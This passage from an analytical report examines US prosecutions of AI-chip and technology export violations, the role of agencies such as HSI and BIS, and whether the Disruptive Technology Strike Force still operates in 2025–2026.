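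The wafer-machine case is closer to traditional export enforcement. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Arrested In U.S. For Alleged Role In Scheme* announced charges against Han Li and Lin Chen over a California-made machine for processing silicon wafers. Agents arrested Chen in Chicago. In October 2024, a Chinese national, evidently Chen, pleaded guilty to exporting the equipment to a company on the Entity List. Axelrod said the Commerce Department had listed the company for its ties to the Chinese military. Axelrod's speech and BIS's review both present the plea as an enforcement success, but neither attributes it to the Strike Force.

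### The GPU cases

Starting in August 2025, the Justice Department announced a series of cases about the chips themselves. In the first, Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang allegedly exported tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips through ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, California, that they founded shortly after the October 2022 licence requirement took effect. Agents reviewed a December 2024 shipment and at least 20 earlier ones, all sent to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. These supposed customers had never paid ALX, which instead received money from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million in January 2024. Agents also seized the pair's phones and found messages about sending chips to China through Malaysia. The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Complaint Alleging they Illegally Shipped to China* credits BIS and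 the FBI but not HSI.

The Justice Department lists HSI first among the agencies that investigated the Tampa case, ahead of DCIS and BIS. Its *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes an indictment of Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li and Jing Chen, whom agents arrested in November 2025. Their front company, Janford Realtor, never took part in a property deal. Raymond, who ran an electronics company in Alabama, allegedly supplied the GPUs.

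According to the indictment, the group sent 400 Nvidia A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two further exports, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. The defendants allegedly received $3.89 million from China, much less than the sums in the other GPU cases. But Ho alone faces nine counts of money laundering and one of conspiracy to launder money, in addition to the export and smuggling charges. Money laundering is one of HSI's specialities, so these counts are consistent with HSI being credited in the case, but they do not prove which agency traced the payments.

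HSI also worked on an Atlanta case against Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, alongside BIS, DCIS and the FBI, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*. In October 2023, English allegedly ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in the name of a Thai company, certified that they were not going to China, and paid more than $20 million towards them. Six hundred of the servers contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. In January 2024, English asked the supplier to add Zheng and Kelly to an email thread about compliance. The supplier noticed that Zheng's company was Chinese and that nobody from the Thai buyer was on the thread. The sale collapsed, as did a later order for 500 servers.

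The evidence of intent is unusually direct. When Kelly drafted a message to potential partners that mentioned customers in China, Zheng replied "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA" and explained that doing so would draw the US government's attention.

The largest case did not involve HSI, and its public account does not mention the Strike Force. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced on 19 March 2026 that prosecutors had charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. They allegedly arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, then had many of them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. The $2.5 billion is the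 value of everything the company bought, though news reports often give it as the value of the smuggled goods. The government's specific figure for servers diverted to China is at least $510 million, over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replica servers to satisfy Super Micro's auditors. They reused some for a Commerce Department inspection, and a surveillance camera recorded Sun and another broker preparing them, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers. An end-use check that relies on counting boxes and reading serial numbers may therefore miss that the real servers are already in China.

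In the U.S. Department of Justice release *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the New York prosecutors credit the FBI and BIS. Sun seems to be the Super Micro contractor whose guilty plea AsiaOne reported in October 2026. Chang was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

Greg Lui was arrested on 1 October 2026, two days after an indictment. Prosecutors allege that his company, EarthMade Computer, smuggled more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. Kovar (2026) reports in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. In one transaction, Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and had them sent to Kuala Lumpur.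 They then went on to a buyer in China, according to what a co-conspirator later told an official in Malaysia.

An FBI official said in the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) that Lui had allegedly sold to the Chinese government. Prosecutors do not need to prove that, as they did with Ding's espionage charges, because an unlicensed export to a private Chinese buyer is just as illegal. The announcement quotes officials from the FBI, DCIS and BIS but none from HSI. This is weaker evidence than a credit line, though it suggests that HSI did not lead the investigation. (Anyone searching for newer cases should know that the department now writes "Super Intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence".)

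The table applies both parts of the test and lists each outcome with the date of the latest public report used here. Charges without a conviction remain allegations.

| Case | Charged | Technology | Destination | Alleged value | Agencies credited | Strike Force named? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | May 2023 | Self-driving source code | China | Not stated | FBI, BIS and HSI, for the first five cases together | Yes | Left for China (February 2024) |
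| Marchenko | September 2023 | Military-grade microelectronics | Russia | Not stated | BIS | Yes | Three years in prison (July 2024) |
| Ding | March 2024 | Google AI trade secrets | China | Not stated | FBI, BIS | Yes | Theft convictions stand; one day under a year in prison; appealing (October 2026) |
| Han Li and Lin Chen | April 2024 | Wafer-processing machine | China | Not stated | BIS | Not by BIS | One guilty plea (October 2024) |
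| Geng and Yang | August 2025 | AI GPUs | China | Tens of millions of dollars | BIS, FBI | No | Charged (August 2025) |
| Ho, Raymond, Li and Chen | November 2025 | Nvidia A100, H100 and H200 GPUs | China | $3.89 million received | HSI, DCIS, BIS | No | Charged (November 2025) |
| Liaw, Chang and Sun | March 2026 | AI servers | China | At least $510 million diverted | FBI, BIS | No | Apparent guilty plea by Sun (October 2026) |
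| Zheng, Kelly and English | March 2026 | AI servers | China | $170 million order, not completed | BIS, DCIS, HSI, FBI | No | Charged (March 2026) |
| Lui | September 2026 | AI servers | China | Over $300 million | FBI, DCIS and BIS officials quoted | Not in officials' statements | Arrested (October 2026) |

HSI therefore has a confirmed role in two of these five GPU cases and in Operation Gatekeeper. Los Angeles, New York and Atlanta had Strike Force cells, but the announcements of the Geng, Liaw and Zheng cases do not name the Strike Force. Tampa was not among the original Strike Force cities or the districts added in 2024.

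### Did the Strike Force add cases?

Steptoe observes that the first five cases generally came from investigations that predated the Strike Force. This supports the criticism that officials put a new name on cases they would have brought anyway. The timing makes that plausible, because prosecutors announced the five cases only three months after the launch, whereas Gatekeeper took about a year. If other cases take that long, agents had started on most of the first 14 before the Strike Force existed.

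BIS's answer, given by Axelrod, is that the 25 cases were a 50% increase in "such actions" over the previous two years. That implies about 17 earlier cases and eight additional ones. Without the first five, there are still 20, roughly a fifth more than before. The pace also held up, which relabelling alone does not easily explain. The Strike Force charged 14 cases in its first twelve months and another 11 in the following ten, when it should have had fewer inherited investigations left.

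However, the comparison does not isolate the Strike Force's effect. Sweeping new export restrictions followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and created new crimes to prosecute. Half of the first-year cases concerned Russia, and KleptoCapture was already pursuing such networks. Axelrod also did not say how officials chose the earlier cases, which they had to identify retrospectively because nobody was labelling cases for a Strike Force in 2021.

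The increase is probably real, but how much of it is due to the Strike Force is unknown. BIS did change what its agents worked on, raising the share of its cases that involved a priority technology, user or use from 70% to more than 85% in a year. Axelrod called choosing investigations a "zero-sum game", in which taking on one case means leaving another. If so, some of the additional Strike Force cases may have replaced other export cases that BIS would have pursued.

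## Whether the Strike Force still operates under the second Trump administration

The Strike Force probably still exists formally. Nobody appears to have abolished it, but the last known official announcement attributing a case to it is from 1 April 2025. The two departments that lead it have since announced several large chip cases without using its name. Their agents still investigate illegal exports, though the Justice Department has far fewer specialist prosecutors for these cases than in 2024.

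### The February 2025 memos

On 5 February 2025, soon after the Senate confirmed her as attorney general, Pamela Bondi issued more than a dozen memos to Justice Department staff, two of which affected export enforcement. *Total Elimination of Cartels and Transnational Criminal Organizations* (2025) disbanded Task Force KleptoCapture, which had shared the Strike Force's Russian cases, and redirected its resources to the fight against drug cartels. *General Policy Regarding Charging, Plea Negotiations, and Sentencing* (2025) disbanded the National Security Division's Corporate Enforcement Unit. The department had set up that unit in 2023 to pursue companies, mostly for evading sanctions and export controls, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *Bondi DOJ Pivots on Approach to National Security Enforcement*.

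Bondi did not mention the Strike Force in either memo. The omission matters because she named the units she wanted to close, including KleptoCapture, the corporate unit, the Foreign Influence Task Force and two teams that pursued the assets of corrupt foreign officials. She also rescinded earlier policies that conflicted with the new ones, but only those on charging, plea bargaining and sentencing, which would not cover an interagency task force. The Commerce Department co-leads the Strike Force, and an attorney general has no authority over that department. Bondi could have withdrawn the Justice Department's prosecutors from the Strike Force, but neither memo does so.

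The National Security Division also continued to supervise ordinary export prosecutions. Bondi suspended some of its approval requirements only for investigations of designated cartels and other criminal organisations. The law firm White & Case's *DOJ implements major changes to national security priorities* argues that companies should not read the memos as a retreat from export enforcement. It cites a presidential memorandum of 4 February 2025 directing the attorney general to investigate and prosecute Iran's efforts to evade export controls. The presidential memorandum is good evidence that the administration wanted export prosecutions to continue, but it does not indicate whether they would continue under the Strike Force.

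No later public order seems to have ended, renamed or renewed the Strike Force. The departments launched it with an announcement and staffed it from existing agencies, so they could let it lapse without any formal act.

### Uses of the name since January 2025

The Justice Department used the Strike Force's name at least twice after President Trump returned to office, first in February 2025, when prosecutors expanded the charges against Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, and again on 1 April, in *Iranian Company and Two Iranian Nationals Charged*. In the second case, prosecutors accused Hossein Akbari, Reza Amidi and their company, Rah Roshd, of conspiring to obtain American parts for Iranian attack drones. One such drone, which Ukraine's air force shot down in September 2022, contained parts from several American companies. Akbari and Amidi allegedly posed as representatives of firms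 in the United Arab Emirates and Belgium, in one case using an email address with a misspelled company name.

Eight weeks after Bondi's memos, officials said they had coordinated the Iranian case through the Strike Force, which they described in the present tense as jointly led by the two departments. The Strike Force evidently survived the memos, but the officials' statement is much weaker evidence about whether it was still operating in late 2026.

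*In the 'Strike Zone'*, a September 2025 New York Law Journal article by three lawyers at Pryor Cashman, states that the Strike Force "remains in operation". The only recent charges it cites as support are those in the Iranian case, so it adds little independent evidence. It also quotes an observer at a 2025 Commerce Department conference who described enforcement against China as "hot, Russia not so much". If the observer was right, the Strike Force had lost much of its earlier work, since by the lawyers' count Russia was the destination in more than half of its charged cases.

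Budget documents for 2027 are harder to interpret. The Justice Department's *FY 2027 Budget Request At A Glance* lists export-control enforcement among the National Security Division's priorities. It names a task force on the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and another that targets violent gangs, but not the Strike Force. The department's longer *FY 2027 Performance Budget Congressional Submission* also omits the Strike Force from the division's priorities and recent accomplishments. The division's leaders apparently no longer promote it as an achievement. But other offices already pay its agents and prosecutors, so it has no obvious need for its own budget line.

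The U.S. Department of Justice now displays a banner above its 2023 release on the first five Strike Force cases, warning that the page is archived and may be outdated. The department seems to have archived old pages in bulk, whatever their subject, so the banner is weak evidence that the Strike Force has closed. Links in White & Case's footnotes show that the same archive holds unrelated releases, including one on a 2020 seizure of Iranian fuel and one on the cement company Lafarge's 2022 guilty plea.

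A press release that doesn't name the Strike Force does not show that the Strike Force had no part in the case. Axelrod publicly counted the 2024 charges against Eleview International, a Virginia freight forwarder, as a Strike Force case. Eleview let Russian customers order American goods through its website, then shipped them to false end users in Turkey, Finland and Kazakhstan. In February 2026 a judge sentenced its owner to three years in prison and a senior employee to one. The Justice Department's press release, *Virginia company, owner, and senior employee sentenced*, credits BIS and HSI with the investigation and does not mention the Strike Force.

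The department had also counted the case of Chenguang Gong, an engineer who stole missile-detection secrets, as a Strike Force case. (He is not the Gong accused in Operation Gatekeeper.) When he was sentenced to 46 months in November 2025, the Justice Department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison* credited the FBI, the State Department's Diplomatic Security Service and HSI, but again did not mention the Strike Force. Local US Attorney's Offices issued both of these releases, whereas the department's headquarters announced the Iranian charges. Local press officers may have had less reason to publicize a Washington initiative.

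In another case, HSI, DCIS and the Commerce Department's export enforcement office jointly investigated Bence Horvath, who bought 200 military-grade radios and planned to send them to Russia through Latvia. Customs and Border Protection detained the shipment. The Justice Department's *Hungarian-Spanish Citizen Sentenced in Scheme to Export U.S. Military-Grade Radios* (2025) reports his 31-month sentence. Although all three investigating agencies are Strike Force members, prosecutors do not seem to have called it a Strike Force case at any stage.

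| Announcement | Case | Period of the conduct | Agencies credited or quoted | Strike Force named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Ding, expanded charges | 2022–2023 | FBI, BIS | Yes |
| April 2025 | Akbari and Amidi, charges | 2020–2025 | FBI | Yes |
| September 2025 | Horvath, sentence | From 2023 | HSI, DCIS, Commerce | No |
| November 2025 | Chenguang Gong, sentence | Mainly 2023 | FBI, Diplomatic Security Service, HSI | No |
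| December 2025 | Operation Gatekeeper, charges and pleas | 2024–2025 | BIS, HSI, FBI | No |
| February 2026 | Eleview, sentences | 2022–2023 | BIS, HSI | No |

### Megaspeed

The strongest sign that the name has fallen out of use is a statement that the Strike Force's two lead departments issued on 17 November 2026. The Justice Department's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under investigation for possible diversion of advanced chips. In it, the departments defended their record against chip smugglers without mentioning HSI or the Strike Force, which they had created for this kind of work.

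According to the statement, the Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity while monitoring for diverted chips and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents also visited Megaspeed's site with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation.

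After a week of heavy public attention to Megaspeed, the departments said they wanted to correct inaccurate reporting, but they did not say which reports they meant. Their chronology suggests that Washington was looking into the company before journalists noticed it. It doesn't explain why the departments still had no charges to announce 17 months after the site visit. The delay may be justified, since the company, its chief executive and presumably many of the records are abroad. The departments also gave no estimate of how many chips, if any, had reached China.

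Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed within about a month of the request for records. The departments did not say that the request caused this, but the timing suggests that an investigation can cut off a buyer's supply long before prosecutors are ready to go to court.

### The administration's totals

In the same statement, the departments said that under the Trump administration prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors". They did not list the cases, but Operation Gatekeeper and the five GPU prosecutions that began between August 2025 and September 2026 also have 17 defendants, 16 people and Hsu's company, Hao Global. If these are the six investigations, HSI had a credited role in three of them, which account for 11 of the 17 defendants. By that measure HSI's part in chip enforcement is considerable,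 even though the joint statement does not mention it.

The figure of "billions" appears to depend on the Super Micro case. The six cases add up to a little over $1 billion if that case is counted at the $510 million in servers that prosecutors specifically say went to China, rather than at the buyer's $2.5 billion in total purchases. That sum includes the Atlanta order, which the supplier never filled. The true value may well be higher, since the $510 million covers only a few weeks.

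The departments also claimed an eighteen-fold increase in Commerce's monetary penalties compared with the Biden administration. They gave neither the totals nor the periods they compared, so readers cannot check the ratio from the statement. A few large settlements, such as the one with Applied Materials, can make up most of a penalty total, so a rise does not show that agents are catching more smugglers.

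### Fewer prosecutors and other priorities

The Justice Department's Counterintelligence and Export Control Section, which supervises export prosecutions across the country, went from 45 criminal prosecutors in mid-2024 to 27 about a year and a half later, according to the department's longer budget submission. The number of matters stayed at roughly 1,500, so the average load rose from about 33 per prosecutor to about 56. These matters include espionage and sanctions as well as exports, and local prosecutors are mainly responsible for many of them, under the section's supervision.

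Companies have meanwhile sent the division more voluntary disclosures of possible violations, with increases of 50% in 2024 and another 67% in 2025. The division told Congress that rebuilding the section was "necessary", but it requested no new programme money for 2027. It asked for four more positions overall but six fewer attorneys. Three of the four additional positions seem to come from moving a gang task force into its budget.

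The submission also reports that the section charged 67 cases in fiscal 2025, compared with 139 in 2024 and 163 in 2023, but these totals are not directly comparable. In 2025 the division began to separate cases in which it was a partner from those on which it was only consulted, and the 67 includes only partnership cases. The earlier totals include cases of all kinds, so the apparent halving may be largely or entirely due to the change in counting.

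Export cases could continue even if the Strike Force closed. After Bondi disbanded the Corporate Enforcement Unit, prosecutors still obtained a guilty plea and nearly $118 million in criminal penalties from Cadence Design Systems, an American company that had exported chip-design tools to a restricted Chinese military university. The Strike Force could also survive in name but achieve little if it lost its prosecutors.

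HSI's capacity is harder to measure. HSI is part of ICE, which is best known for immigration enforcement, so ICE's leaders can move agents from export cases to immigration work without formally changing the Strike Force. The credit lines show that HSI still works on export cases. But Horvath, Chenguang Gong and Eleview all committed their crimes mostly or entirely before 2025, and a sentencing in 2026 may reflect work that HSI agents finished two years earlier. Gatekeeper is better evidence because agents ran its undercover operation in May 2025, though the affidavits do not make clear how much of it HSI did.

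A better test would be the number of export investigations that HSI opens each year, which was 1,503 in fiscal 2023. A comparable figure for 2025 or 2026 would show whether immigration work had reduced the number of export cases. The count would still not reflect a loss of experienced agents, which matters more in a chip case than in a routine seizure.

Prosecutors' incentives have changed. In the charging memo, Bondi told US Attorneys' Offices to pursue immigration crimes that law enforcement agencies brought to them. Prosecutors who turn down such a case must report the decision to headquarters as urgent, and each office must submit quarterly statistics on its immigration referrals, cases and sentences. Bondi set no similar reporting duty for export cases. An HSI agent who brings a prosecutor one case of each kind can therefore expect the prosecutor to feel more pressure to take the immigration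 case.

The administration has also created a competing structure for joint investigations. Executive Order 14159 requires the Justice Department to help establish Homeland Security Task Forces in every state, according to another Justice Department memo. The memo lists them among measures against illegal immigration and drug cartels, but it also quotes a warning that some immigrants have engaged in "espionage, economic espionage", so the task forces could perhaps take on a technology-theft case with a foreign suspect. This is weak evidence that they replace the Strike Force, since the passage does not mention export controls or a role for the Commerce Department.

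### Licensing chips while prosecuting smugglers

Enforcement also depends on which exports remain illegal. In January 2026 the administration made it easier to obtain a licence to sell Nvidia's H200 to China, but in November it tightened the rules for chips elsewhere.

The H200 policy may help prosecutors, since smugglers can no longer argue that BIS would have refused any application they made. But it also makes some evidence less useful. When almost no H200 could lawfully go to China, finding one there was strong evidence that somebody had broken the law. Once licensed chips arrive, investigators would have to match serial numbers to licences to tell a smuggled H200 from a legal one. If defence lawyers cite the policy at sentencing, prosecutors can reply that smuggling prevents BIS from vetting the buyer, as it could with a licence application.

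The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires licences for chips going to overseas data centres that remotely supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. It also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt from the five-country requirement if they meet reporting conditions. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) described the rule as the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, who had by then left as Nvidia's chief executive.

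The five-country requirement may matter most to prosecutors. Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand appears in nearly all of the GPU cases, either as a stop on the route or as the home of a supposed buyer. Until November, prosecutors who could prove that servers had gone to Malaysia generally also had to show that the exporter meant them for China or that the buyer had a Chinese parent company. Now the unlicensed shipment to Malaysia can be a crime in itself, if the exporter acted wilfully and no exemption applies. Agents will not need foreign bank records or a cooperative witness to prove where the servers went next. However, the rule does not cover earlier shipments, and smugglers may respond by routing servers through a country outside the five.

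BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with measures including import restrictions and tighter export rules. But the change relies heavily on companies, which must investigate who owns and controls their customers. Powers (2026) notes in *Mind the Gap*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, that the Commerce Department has emphasised enforcement while engaging less with industry. That could backfire, because suppliers are often the first to notice a suspicious order and are less likely to report it if they do not understand the rules. BIS will also have to process the new licence applications and check more shipments, and its enforcement unit was already asking Congress to more than double its staff.
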